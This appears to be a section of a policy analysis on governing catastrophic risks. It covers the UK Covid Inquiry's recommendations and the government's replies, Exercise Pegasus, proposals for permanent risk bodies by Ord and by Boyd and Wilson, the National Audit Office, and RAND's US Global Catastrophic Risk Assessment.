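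Hallett also wanted the reports to Parliament to list which recommendations the government had accepted or rejected, and to compare the cost of reducing each risk with the cost of accepting it. When the UK government closed that recommendation, it described an annual statement on risks, preparedness and current work, but did not mention a cost–benefit analysis, which would have helped Parliament judge whether the Treasury was spending too little on prevention.

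### A new approach to risk assessment

Hallett wanted officials to stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and consider a range of scenarios for each risk. She also wanted them to consider how to prevent each emergency, its effects in combination with other emergencies, long-term dangers, the people most likely to suffer, and the country's ability to respond. Under her proposals, the UK and devolved governments would assess how risks differed between the four nations.

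UK Government officials replied that departments already had to consider several scenarios. They kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for general capabilities, such as equipment and staff, useful in many kinds of emergency. This is a sensible way to decide how much of a capability to have, but not which capabilities to build. For example, preparing for a very severe influenza pandemic had not given the country a system for mass testing.

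Officials had already made some of the changes. In 2023 the Cabinet Office added an analysis of linked risks to the NSRA. The UK Health Security Agency was assessing more health hazards, including scenarios in which countermeasures reduce the harm. This directly addresses the fault Hancock and Whitty described.

Most of this recommendation repeated advice the Royal Academy of Engineering gave the government in September 2021, which Hallett cited throughout her chapter on risk. Her support seems to have helped. Ministers made no firm promise about the Academy's preparedness matrix in 2022, but in their reply to Hallett they committed to piloting it by 2026.

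### Exercise Pegasus

Hallett wanted each pandemic exercise to cover every stage, from the first outbreak to repeated waves over several years. Governments would publish the findings within three months and, within six months, name who would act on them. These deadlines were meant to prevent a repeat of Exercise Alice, whose recommendations were kept private and led to little action.

The UK Government agreed to publish the findings of its largest exercises unless it had a good reason not to, such as national security. It said reviewing them could take up to a year. It declined to promise a pandemic exercise every three years because it also needed to rehearse other catastrophes. The government plans one large national exercise a year until 2030, so a pandemic exercise every three years would take up about a third of them. The government's objection is sensible, particularly for anyone worried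 about dangers that Britain has not faced recently.

In Exercise Solaris, a tabletop rehearsal, 17 local resilience forums reported inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*. Exercise Pegasus followed on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. The three days covered the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the harm once it had spread. Participants faced a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Because the virus was neither influenza nor a coronavirus, it was harder for participants to rely on plans for the last pandemic.

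According to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*, a minister told the Lords in January 2026 that a fourth phase of the exercise, on recovery, would take place that summer. By March, officials had used early findings from the exercise in the UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy, and had promised a full report in winter 2026.

That is at least thirteen months after the last of the three days, compared with the three months Hallett wanted. The government can argue that the exercise did not end until the recovery phase, but the delay lets departments leave faults uncorrected for longer without anyone outside government knowing. Pegasus was a much larger test than Alice, and the government used some of its findings within five months. The full report will be more useful if it assigns each action to a department with a deadline, so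 that outsiders can check whether the work is done.

### The statutory body and what replaced it

Hallett's tenth recommendation was a permanent body, independent of government and established by law, to cover the whole UK. It would have had four tasks:

- to give the four governments strategic advice on planning for whole-system emergencies;
- to consult voluntary groups and local directors of public health about protecting vulnerable people;
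- to assess how well prepared the country was;
- to recommend what capabilities it would need.

Hallett wanted a temporary version of the body within twelve months, so that work could start before Parliament passed a law. The body would have resembled the independent office that the Lords committee proposed in 2021, though she did not ask for a chief risk officer to lead it. It could advise governments but not overrule them or spend their money.

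In January 2025 the government accepted that independent advice and assessment were "essential" but said it needed more time to decide how to provide them. Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, called this a swerve. In March, Hallett wrote to ministers about their reply. McFadden (2025), in *CDL letter to Baroness Hallett*, answered two weeks later that the government's resilience review would deal with independent scrutiny.

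In July 2025, shortly before Hallett's deadline for the temporary body, the UK government agreed that further independent scrutiny was needed to reduce groupthink, but said this did not require a new statutory body. It pointed to existing scrutiny by the National Audit Office, the Public Accounts Committee and the expert panels that review the NSRA.

Instead, the UK Resilience Academy would convene panels of experts to examine one whole-system risk at a time. Each panel would have an outside chair, read documents, interview senior officials and make recommendations. The government promised to publish the panels' conclusions and its own response, except for classified material. The panels were due to start work in April 2026. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) confirms that experts from outside government carried out a pilot review in December 2025 and wrote a report.

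This arrangement could provide useful criticism quickly and without legislation. Specialists in power networks are also better qualified than a general committee to review plans for a national blackout. But the panels lack several features of Hallett's design. Ministers can end them without asking Parliament, and the Cabinet Office, which co-leads planning for these risks, controls the programme. A panel that studies only one risk may also fail to notice when two plans depend on the same staff, one of the weaknesses that Hallett and the engineers both criticised. The commitment to publish was an important safeguard, but the Cabinet Office did not repeat it in its progress report of July 2026.

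### Was the Inquiry worth its cost?

The first report came more than three years after Johnson's announcement, and ministers took another year to decide on the statutory body. Public hearings continued until March 2026 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). The seventh report, on testing, tracing and isolation, appeared on 19 November 2026, more than ten years after Exercise Alice. McKee and colleagues found that British inquiries had already become expensive. With ten modules and almost three years of hearings, this one almost certainly cost far more than most.

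Hallett accepted that expert commissions, such as those in Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Australia, may be quicker and cheaper, but argued that the inquiry's extra time and money were justified. Most of the commissions could not compel evidence or sworn testimony, and they did not give bereaved people a formal role. Hallett was defending her own inquiry, but the missing SARS plan supports her argument, because a reviewer without legal powers might have accepted the government's repeated statements that the plan existed.

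The Inquiry's legal powers contributed less to its recommendations. The engineers had given similar advice on risk assessment in only eight months and without such powers, and the Lords committee had already proposed an independent office. Ministers put off a decision on that office until Hallett reported, so her inquiry both delayed the reform and gave it new support. Such delays may matter more than the cost of a review meant to prevent the next catastrophe.

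One advantage of the Inquiry's length was that Hallett was still in office when the governments replied and could question them about their replies. The Lords committee, by contrast, had dissolved on the day it reported. The law did not require ministers to answer Hallett, but all four governments met her deadline. In November 2025 the government also began publishing a dashboard of its progress, the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), and a year later it announced a redesign of the dashboard. Even so, ministers did not agree to create the statutory body.

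Hallett cannot press for her recommendations once the Inquiry closes. *Public inquiry recommendations*, by the law firm Saunders Law, describes renewed calls for an independent body to monitor what governments do after public inquiries. Such a body would also have needed a remit covering the government's own exercises to ask in 2017 what had happened to the twelve actions from Exercise Alice.

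## Proposals for a permanent independent body

The Lords committee, the engineers' panel and Hallett's inquiry were all temporary. In 2021 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a permanent system, costing £8.26 million a year, that would include an institute outside government to audit the state's work on extreme risks. The same year, two researchers in New Zealand proposed a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks. Britain's National Audit Office and Climate Change Committee are permanent and do related work, so some of the arguments about permanence can be compared with their experience.

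### The three lines of defence

Private companies, including financial firms, often divide their risk work into three lines of defence. In a bank, for example, the staff who make loans are responsible for managing the risk that borrowers will not repay. A chief risk officer sets limits and challenges the lenders' judgement, but makes no loans. Auditors check whether the lenders kept to the limits and whether the limits were sensible. Each group may catch mistakes that the others have missed or are reluctant to report.

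In *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, Ord (2021) applied this model to the British government. He drew on research by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, who found no set process, body of expertise or oversight mechanism to ensure that ministries' risk plans were adequate. His plan covered each line of defence and included a fund to start the work.

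| Part of the plan | Where it would sit | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight risk units | Inside ministries and the national research funding agency | 24 | £2.1 million |
| Chief Risk Officer and Office for Risk Management | At the centre of government, with some independence from politics | 11 | £1.0 million |
| National Extreme Risks Institute | Outside government, as a separate legal entity | 13 | £1.0 million |
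| Fund for the first changes | Under the Chief Risk Officer | – | £4.1 million |

The units would manage extreme risks day to day. The largest, with six people, would work on biological security, and its projects would include having companies screen synthetic DNA orders for dangerous pathogens. A unit for AI would track progress in the field and bring technical experts into government. The climate unit would concentrate on the possibility of temperatures rising by more than six degrees, which Ord put at about 5%. Other units would cover defence and cybersecurity, the electricity grid, research, the government's own risk management, and international work. Ord insisted that all the units' staff belong fully to their ministries, so that colleagues did not see them as agents of the Chief Risk Officer.

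The Chief Risk Officer would assign each risk to a minister, hold the minister to account for the response, and check that ministries' plans were adequate. The officer would also run regular vulnerability assessments, covering the strength of existing protections, the country's ability to manage the crisis, and how fast the danger would develop. These assessments are close to the preparedness matrix that the engineers recommended later that year. Ord wanted the office to develop from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat but also to be a non-departmental public body, which works at arm's length from ministers. Doing both would have been difficult because the secretariat was part of the Cabinet Office.

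The Institute would audit this work and advise on it. Six of its thirteen staff would be specialists, one each for AI, biosecurity, climate, defence, the grid and government risk management. One person would therefore have to judge the state's work on AI across every ministry. That person might be able to notice a missing plan, but not to test many plans in detail.

Ord proposed that the Institute submit its recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer, who would be responsible for carrying them out. This could make it awkward for the Institute, as an auditor, to criticise the officer. To address this, Ord proposed an oversight committee chaired by the head of the Institute. The officer would report to both the committee and the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant. He took the idea from companies whose risk officers report to both the chief executive and the chair of a risk committee,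 who is usually independent.

### What £8.26 million would buy

More than half of the fund, £2.19 million, would go to AI. It would pay for six experts to monitor progress in AI, sixteen new technical posts across government, and a scheme to recruit outside specialists. A further £318,000 would pay for a senior official to connect biologists with the security services, and for meetings and research.

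Several of the most ambitious projects had no cost estimate. Ord wanted the government to provide computing power for AI safety research, and the National Health Service to identify unknown infections by sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample, but he left the units to work out the cost of both. The £8.26 million would therefore pay for an organisation and some early work, but not for most of the protective measures it might recommend.

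A small reduction in risk would justify the organisation's cost. If a disaster that would cost Britain £100 billion had a 1% chance of happening in any year, the expected loss would be £1 billion a year. Reducing that chance to 0.99% would cut the expected loss by £10 million a year, enough to pay for the whole system. It is less clear whether 48 people could bring about even that reduction, since they would depend on ministries and the Treasury to act.

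Ord's own argument rested on much larger stakes. He estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, including one in ten from AI that does not share human aims and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. He put the risk from all natural hazards together at one in 10,000. In *Three lines of defence*, his evidence to the Lords committee, he described these as rough personal estimates with which other experts would differ. A reader who thinks they are far too high could still accept the proposal, because the calculation above does not use them.

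That evidence contained an earlier version of the plan, with a Deputy National Security Adviser instead of the Chief Risk Officer. The adviser would have taken over the NSRA and the team that produced it. An official already working at the centre of national security might have had more influence over ministries but would have been less independent of the government.

Ord also told the committee that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million, and that about twenty experts were interested in leading or working in the new bodies. The £5 million would have funded the Institute for almost five years. But the donors and experts came from the community working on extreme risks, and researchers from that community had prepared the recommendations on which Ord based the fund. Although the Institute would have been independent of ministers, it would probably have been less independent of the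 people who had campaigned for its priorities.

Ord and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, included the design in a wider programme, *Future Proof*. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, they timed it for that year's government spending review. They also asked for a national biosecurity centre, more money for AI safety research, greater caution over experiments that make pathogens deadlier, and a £3 million prize for developing the sequencing technique.

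The Lords committee also asked for a Government Chief Risk Officer. Ord, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER and Angus Mercer of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience then restated the case in CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. They stressed that different government bodies should manage the three lines, and that the officer should coordinate experts rather than be one. They also suggested that Britain persuade other countries to copy the system, and that chief risk officers meet yearly to compare their assessments. By late 2026 the British government had created neither the post nor the Institute.

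### A parliamentary commissioner for New Zealand

*Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) argued that New Zealand's ministries could not manage extreme risks alone. It said that daily business takes up their time, each thinks its own risks are important, and few monitor the dangers that the government itself creates. The government keeps its national risk register secret, but the paper reports that it apparently covers 42 risks. Matt Boyd, who runs a research company, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health, paid for the study themselves.

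Boyd and Wilson wanted a body that would look ahead, gather information centrally, coordinate ministries, stay out of politics, work openly, adapt to new knowledge and be accountable. They compared eight designs against these criteria. A risk team in the prime minister's department already existed and was close to power, but it worked in secret and politicians could use it for their own ends. A Ministry for the Future would depend on its minister. Advisers in every ministry would know their fields, but familiar problems might take attention away from new ones.

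Boyd and Wilson preferred a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, working with a select committee. They based the role on New Zealand's parliamentary commissioner for the environment, an office of Parliament that gives independent advice. A select committee can hold inquiries and tends to last, but its members are politicians with their own priorities, so Boyd and Wilson did not think it could do the work alone.

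The commissioner could also help government departments with the briefings on long-term issues newly required by the Public Service Act 2020. The head of every department has to publish one every three years, independently of ministers. Boyd and Wilson thought departments would need help to include extreme risks in these briefings and to search for problems nobody had yet identified.

The commissioner's main advantage over Ord's design is reporting to Parliament, which would allow the commissioner to publish criticism without relying on the officials concerned to pass it on. But Boyd and Wilson gave their proposed body a very long list of tasks: ranking the risks, improving the register, designing and revising a national strategy, coordinating ministries and overseeing their work. The three lines of defence would separate several of these jobs, whereas this commissioner would design the strategy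 and later have to judge its quality.

### The National Audit Office

Britain's National Audit Office is much larger than any of the proposed bodies and has a stronger legal position. It had about 880 staff in 2011 (National Audit Office 2011). Its head certifies the accounts of all government departments and has statutory authority to report to Parliament on how economically, efficiently and effectively they use their resources.

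Its reports also lead to hearings and formal government replies. In December 2025, for example, the office published an analysis of the asylum system. The Public Accounts Committee questioned officials in January 2026 and published its own report on 5 June, and the government replied in August in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*. The government later reports what it has done about the committee's recommendations in the *Treasury Minutes Progress Report*, which lists inquiries going back to the late 2010s, including one on reducing danger at the Sellafield nuclear site.

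The National Audit Office surveyed departments for *Managing risks to improve public services* (2004) and found that only a quarter were confident they had an overall view of the risks they faced. In a 2011 guide, it called for clear ownership of risks. Its *Overcoming challenges to managing risks in government* (2023) still included leadership, expertise and looking ahead among the subjects on which officials needed advice.

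The latest study, the National Audit Office's *Risk management in government*, appeared on 18 November 2026, two days after the second Lords report. It examined departments' skills and systems, their leaders' attitudes, and whether officials used risk information when making decisions. It found that many public bodies had strengthened their arrangements, with help from a central team, the Risk Centre of Excellence, but that most of the progress was in tools, frameworks and processes. Departments still varied greatly in how much risk affected their decisions, how well they managed risks that crossed organisational boundaries, and how they responded to new threats.

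These findings are consistent with the complaints of the Lords committees and Hallett, but they concern a much broader subject. The auditors defined risk as the effect of uncertainty on the government's objectives, which includes fraud, staff shortages, late projects and opportunities. A department could therefore improve on most of their measures and still have no plan for an engineered pathogen. The auditors also did not assess whether the government's spending on risk management was good value overall.

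The office keeps a public tracker of every recommendation it has published since 1 April 2019. An outsider can therefore look up old advice without searching through separate reports and replies, as most of the reviews described so far require. The Cabinet Office's dashboard for the COVID-19 Inquiry is similar, but the government runs it and it covers only one inquiry.

### Auditing a disaster before it happens

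The National Audit Office examined pandemic preparedness in 2021. Its *Cross-government* page lists a report on preparedness for the early stages of future pandemics, due in spring 2027. The engineers' panel and both Lords committees will have finished their reports by then, but the auditors will still be able to return to the subject and question the departments responsible.

They can also study a catastrophe that has not happened, which statutory inquiries seldom can. In March 2026 the National Audit Office's *Resilience to severe space weather* covered solar storms, which the Lords committee had used as a case study in 2021. Unmanned Airspace, a news site on drones and air traffic, reports that the auditors found that forecasting had improved and that the government had done some testing of its response. The government had invested about £6.7 million in the Met Office's forecasting centre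 in 2025–26 and committed around £300 million to a European satellite mission. But it did not fully understand how different sectors planned to respond.

New Power's *Government could do more to prepare for space weather effects, says NAO* reports that the auditors also found ministers had not decided how resilient the country should be to a severe storm, or what level of resilience their spending would provide. Ministers also did not know how much they spent on the risk in total. The Met Office assessed the danger, while three ministries shared responsibility for prevention and response. The auditors could point out that there was no target, but setting one was up to ministers.

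Cybersecurity is different because the government had set a target. Its strategy for 2022 to 2030 promised that key public organisations would be "significantly hardened to cyber attack by 2025". Computer Weekly reports that the auditors interviewed officials in 2024 and concluded that the government had not improved fast enough to meet the target, and that a skills shortage was the biggest obstacle. Poireault (2026) reports in *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit* that in September 2026 the government was moving away from mandatory controls after a critical audit of its 2022 strategy. This is good evidence that an audit can change a policy, though it is too early to tell whether the new approach will make public services safer.

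### The Climate Change Committee

Des Browne suggested the Climate Change Committee to ministers as a model. The committee gives expert advice and reports to Parliament on progress. For most extreme risks, Britain has no body that does both. An auditor usually starts from the government's existing aims, while an expert adviser can also recommend different ones.

Progress in cutting emissions is easier for such a body to assess than preparation for most extreme risks, because a country can measure its emissions every year and compare them with a target. Adaptation (preparing for floods, heat and other effects of climate change) is more like preparing for a pandemic or a power failure, because success depends on many ministries and nobody can be sure of it until severe weather comes.

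The National Audit Office found the government underprepared for extreme weather. It also reported that, since announcing its plans in 2020, the Environment Agency had cut by 40% its forecast of how many more properties would gain better flood protection. The National Audit Office's *Government’s climate risk* reviews what 31 public bodies disclosed about climate risks in 2025–26. BusinessGreen's *National Audit Office warns government efforts to track climate risks* (2026) describes a "mixed picture", with the work still at an early stage.

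A permanent adviser has therefore not been enough to make the government prepare well for climate hazards, though preparations might have been worse without the committee. Climate change is one of the best-known long-term dangers, with a large body of research and many people campaigning for action. A permanent body for less familiar risks would probably find it harder to get ministers to act.

### The case for permanence

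One argument for a permanent body is that people forget past disasters. Hilton and Baylon observed that governments often tighten preparations after a disaster and then relax them, as they have done with financial regulation between crises. Ord and his co-authors called this a cycle of panic and neglect. A permanent body could have asked every year whether the recommendations from Exercise Alice had been carried out.

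Governments also stop work when people leave. In New Zealand, the government's chief science adviser, Peter Gluckman, began a series of reports on understanding risk. Boyd and Wilson note that it ended after his term finished and the government changed. A legal duty to report at set intervals would have made it harder for the work to lapse unnoticed.

Making a review body permanent can also keep it from focusing too much on the latest crisis. Ord notes that officials added volcanic ash to Britain's risk assessment only in 2012, after ash from Iceland had caused disruption. The Lords committee and Hallett's inquiry were both set up during a pandemic, and the evidence they heard reflected that. A permanent body could examine solar storms one year and laboratory accidents the next, without waiting for either to happen.

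Preparing for the last disaster can still be useful. Countries that had experienced SARS had better plans for COVID-19 because the two outbreaks were similar. A body that tried too hard to be original could neglect dangers that are likely to return. Its staff might also keep focusing on the hazards they knew best, as British officials did with influenza.

### The objections

Ministers objected that the Lords committee's proposed office might blur accountability, and the same objection applies to these designs. If a Chief Risk Officer approved a ministry's plan and it then failed, the minister could blame the officer. Supporters of the three lines reply that ministries would still own their risks, and that the officer would make it clearer who was responsible for what.

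That defence is convincing for the Institute but weaker for the Chief Risk Officer. The National Audit Office has criticised departments' risk management for more than twenty years without taking over any of it, and no minister could plausibly claim that the auditors had written a failed plan. The Chief Risk Officer, however, would assign the risks, judge the plans and carry out the Institute's advice, and so would share responsibility for the results. That might still be better than a system in which nobody at the centre of government could require a ministry to correct a bad plan.

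Another objection, which ministers made to Hallett's statutory body, is that a permanent body would duplicate existing scrutiny. The auditors' study of solar storms supports this objection, since an extreme risks institute would do the same kind of work. But the auditors have to cover all government spending, so they can study only a few extreme risks at a time. They also work best when a department has a plan or target to examine, and there may be none if no department has recognised the danger.

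Governments could avoid duplication by giving the job to the auditor. In New Zealand, Gluckman and a colleague, Anne Bardsley, proposed that the Auditor-General oversee the assessment of national risks. Boyd and Wilson replied that the task might get too little attention among the Auditor-General's other duties, and that auditors would have to learn to look further ahead. Those are real difficulties, but a specialist team inside the British office would start with legal access to government records, a committee ready to hold hearings and a system for tracking recommendations. A new institute would need years to get these, and might never get them.

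A new body would also need access to secret evidence, which the Lords committee had struggled to get in time. An institute staffed by academics and former officials could have the same difficulty unless Parliament gave it a right to see classified documents and its staff had security clearance. A body can be independent of ministers and still have a right to see their records, as the auditor does, though it may not be able to publish everything it learns.

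Funding creates a similar problem, because a body that depends on a ministry for its budget has a reason not to criticize that ministry. Ord wanted the Institute to be able to raise its own funds, but then it might have to please donors instead. Boyd and Wilson preferred a law that guaranteed continuing funds. A later parliament could repeal such a law, but it would have to do so openly, whereas British ministers needed no vote to close their subcommittee on threats and hazards.

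The hardest objection to answer is that governments can ignore a permanent body. Boyd and Wilson acknowledge that this sometimes seems to happen to New Zealand's environment commissioner. They describe how an unsupportive government made the Public Health Advisory Committee powerless, even though the committee had a basis in law. Their remedies are a clear legal mandate, regular public reports and a named leader close to Parliament and the prime minister.

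The British auditors have most of these advantages, but their results are mixed. Departments reply to them quickly and in public, whereas the Lords committee got no such reply to its central proposal. Yet the auditors were still finding uneven risk management 22 years after their 2004 survey, and the government missed its own target on cyberattacks. Statutory powers can get a reviewer documents, money and a reply, but ministers still decide whether to fund protective measures.

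In arguing for an open risk register, Boyd and Wilson wrote that once a government has made a risk public, it must either address the risk or accept it. A law could make the reply more useful by requiring ministers to choose one of these for each recommendation and give their reasons. They could still refuse to spend the money, but they could no longer agree "in principle" without saying whether they will address the risk.

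## The US Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment

In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on global catastrophic and existential risk every ten years. The Act created no new body, unlike Hallett's proposal for a permanent statutory body in Britain, which ministers later rejected. RAND analysts did the work for the first report and published it in October 2024. They estimated how often supervolcanoes erupt and large asteroids strike, but declined to give probabilities of their own for a catastrophe from nuclear war, an engineered pathogen or AI.

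### What the act requires

The senators' first version of the bill, U.S. Congress' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), would have created an interagency committee on these risks too. The president would then have had to write a strategy based on the committee's recommendations, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *S. 4488, Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The version published in the Congressional Record (2022) on 11 October, as part of an amendment to the annual defence bill, made an assessment the first duty instead. The act, which Congress passed that December as part of the defence bill, left coordination to the homeland security secretary and the administrator of FEMA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which organises federal disaster relief.

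The act covers threats that could seriously harm civilisation or cause human extinction. The examples in the US Code are nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt and extreme climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. The act does not mention AI by name. The Secretary and the administrator must coordinate with senior officials in sixteen groups, including the national security adviser, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the heads of NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency.

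Congress required the report to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next thirty years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. The report must also analyse the most worrying individual threats, list even the very unlikely ones, forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years, and explain what limits the Secretary's ability to assess it. Congress asked for estimates of individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but attached no such condition to the estimate of total risk.

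Several duties follow the assessment.

| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report to four committees of Congress | Secretary of Homeland Security, with FEMA | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
| Add an annex to each federal interagency operational plan, with a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe | Secretary, with FEMA and other departments | None |
| Lead a national exercise to test the strategy | FEMA administrator | One year after the annex |
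| Recommend actions and new legal powers to Congress | Secretary, with FEMA and other departments | None |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | Secretary, with FEMA | One year after the exercise |

The strategy's planners must assume that a catastrophe has disabled several levels of essential infrastructure, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or otherwise unable to help much. The planners must explain how the government would meet people's basic needs, coordinate with charities and local responders, and obtain relief from allies. They must also encourage households to prepare, so that people rely less on the government.

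This strategy would deal with a catastrophe after it had begun. It could save many lives after a supervolcanic eruption, which nobody knows how to prevent, but it would not make a laboratory leak or a nuclear war less likely. The act also gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the work, and it does not require any department to reply to the assessment. A future Secretary could therefore deliver the required report every ten years without anyone reducing the risks.

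### RAND's role and its independence

The Department of Homeland Security's science directorate and FEMA asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center to assess the six hazards. RAND runs the centre under contract, and it is one of the federally funded research and development centres that a 2002 law lets the department set up. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) presents the results.

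The arrangement gave the analysts considerable freedom in their conclusions. Homeland Security does not run the nuclear forces or set climate policy, so its contractor had less reason to protect the client than a British ministry has when it scores its own risk. The report's two peer reviewers included Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies how people judge risks. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who advised on the project, had once argued that preventing human extinction could be worth a great deal even if its probability was very low, so the scepticism in parts of the report did not reflect a view shared across RAND's leadership.

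The department had more control over the subject. The centre agrees each task with the department, and this one was to assess hazards, not the government's readiness for them. Willis and colleagues did not audit FEMA's plans, supplies or exercises. Their report covers how often a supervolcano erupts, but not whether FEMA could feed people after an eruption. The Lords committee and Hallett's inquiry gave less technical detail on most hazards, but they questioned the officials responsible and criticised them by name.

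### Why there is no overall probability

The analysts reviewed published, unclassified research instead of surveying experts themselves. For each hazard they asked how it could lead to a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, how good the evidence was, how the risk would change over the next decade, and what anyone could do about it.

Willis and colleagues considered four kinds of consequence: deaths, on a scale from millions or fewer to billions; damage to ecosystems; breakdown of economies and governments; and loss of human capabilities such as bodily health or control over one's surroundings. They included the last three because an event that killed relatively few people could still be a catastrophe if it stopped societies from functioning.

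The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment gives two reasons for not making probability central. First, there was too little evidence for several hazards. AI is new, the last supervolcanic eruption was in prehistory, and scientists do not fully understand how extreme climate change would unfold. Asking experts for estimates would not have helped much, according to the assessment, because they would have had little evidence to use. Second, the hazards arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability would be more misleading than informative.

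The analysts plotted each danger by how widely its effects would spread and how good the evidence was, instead of using the usual chart of likelihood against impact. They recommended ordinary emergency planning for well-understood regional events, such as a small asteroid strike, and international cooperation for well-understood global ones. For poorly understood dangers, such as an advanced AI with aims of its own, they wanted governments to test plans against many scenarios and choose measures that worked reasonably well in most of them. A risk moves on RAND's chart mainly when researchers learn more about it, whereas on the Royal Academy of Engineering's proposed preparedness matrix it would move as the country's protection improved.

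This approach is a sensible guide to what kind of planning to do, but it is little help in deciding how much to spend. Suppose estimates of the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is then between $100 million and $10 billion a year. Even at the lowest estimate, a measure that cost $10 million a year and cut the risk by a fifth would be worthwhile. Willis and colleagues concluded that the overall risk had been increasing and would probably continue to increase, but they did not estimate how large it was. Such ranges, with the reasons the estimates differ, would have been closer to what Congress requested.

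The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment swaps the standard meanings of "epistemic" and "aleatory" uncertainty. Statisticians normally call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge could reduce it and aleatory if it comes from chance. The mistake does not affect the findings, but it could mislead officials who try to use the framework alongside other work on risk.

### The six hazards compared

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Next decade |
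|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No estimate | Little evidence and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, but very uncertain |
| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km wide every 10 million years | Good geological and astronomical records | Constant or decreasing |
| Climate change | Warming above 2°C this century over 90% likely, above 4°C under 1% | Good for temperatures to 2050, poor for knock-on effects | Increasing |
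| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No overall estimate | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for accidents and engineered pathogens | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | An eruption about every 15,000 years | Clear but incomplete geological record | Constant |

The figures for the two natural hazards imply that, over the thirty years Congress specified, the chance of a supervolcanic eruption is about 1 in 500 and the chance of an impact by a 3 km asteroid is about 1 in 330,000. Such an eruption would destroy everything within about 100 km. Sulphur in the upper atmosphere could then cool the world by one or two degrees for up to three years and damage harvests far away. An asteroid of that size could cause human extinction. Governments can look for asteroids in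 advance, and NASA has tested one way of deflecting them, but there is no credible way to prevent a supervolcanic eruption.

Even the volcanic estimate is less certain than it appears. Studies of rock deposits once put the average interval between these eruptions at anywhere from 45,000 to 714,000 years. As geologists allowed for eroded and undiscovered deposits, the estimate fell to 17,000 years, and a study of sulphur in polar ice gave 14,300. These revisions raised the estimated probability of an eruption several times over, though volcanic activity itself had not changed.

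The range for nuclear war is too wide to be useful as a forecast. Willis and colleagues explained that the risk depends on the decisions of a few leaders and can change quickly. They thought it was growing because relations between nuclear-armed states were worsening and more countries might acquire the weapons. A large war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions through its later effects. According to the summary table, the ecological damage could lead to human extinction, but the chapter on nuclear war describes this as unlikely with existing or foreseeable arsenals.

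### Pandemics

Willis and colleagues divided pandemics by whether they start naturally, through a laboratory accident or through a deliberate act. They expected human activity to make all three kinds more likely. People are moving into animal habitats and travelling more, more laboratories are handling dangerous pathogens, and biotechnology is becoming cheaper and easier to use. The viruses most likely to cause a pandemic are respiratory viruses that carry their genes on a single strand of RNA, such as influenza viruses and coronaviruses, because they mutate quickly and spread easily.

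The evidence is best for natural outbreaks. New infectious diseases emerged more than four times as often in 2004 as in 1940. The analysts estimated that natural pandemics could become two to four times as frequent by 2100, so that one like COVID-19 would occur every 25 to 50 years instead of every century. At those rates, the chance of at least one such pandemic within thirty years would be between 45 and 71%, compared with 26% at the old rate. The upward trend is well supported, but the starting rate is much less certain because it comes from the interval between two events, the influenza of 1918 and COVID-19.

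For laboratory accidents, the report cites a list of 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which people were accidentally or deliberately exposed to highly infectious pathogens. It also cites work by Piers Millett, who later gave evidence to the Lords committee, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They put the worldwide chance of a pandemic from accidents in one type of risky research at between 0.016% and 0.8% a year, a fiftyfold range. Willis and colleagues considered accidents less likely than natural outbreaks, partly because they assumed that laboratories would keep taking precautions. That assumption is one of the main things a government would want an assessment to check.

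The analysts were most cautious about deliberate pandemics. They described an attack as a series of difficult steps, from obtaining a pathogen to releasing it, and thought failure at any step would probably stop the attacker. An attack that made many people ill was becoming easier, but causing a pandemic would be harder, because the pathogen would have to keep spreading from person to person, and scientists cannot reliably predict how genetic changes will alter a virus's behaviour. In one experiment, researchers changed a bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets through the air, but the altered virus did not kill them.

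The report argues that the effects of genetic changes are hard to predict, but one of its examples is wrong. It states that the viruses behind SARS, MERS and COVID-19 share about 96% of their genomes yet cause very different diseases. The COVID-19 virus shares about 79% of its genome with the SARS virus and only about half with the MERS virus, so the differences between the diseases are less surprising. The report also states that MERS has not been shown to spread between people, although in 2015 a single traveller started an outbreak of more than 180 cases, mostly in South Korean hospitals. The effects of genetic changes are still hard to predict, but these viruses are weaker evidence of that than the report suggests.

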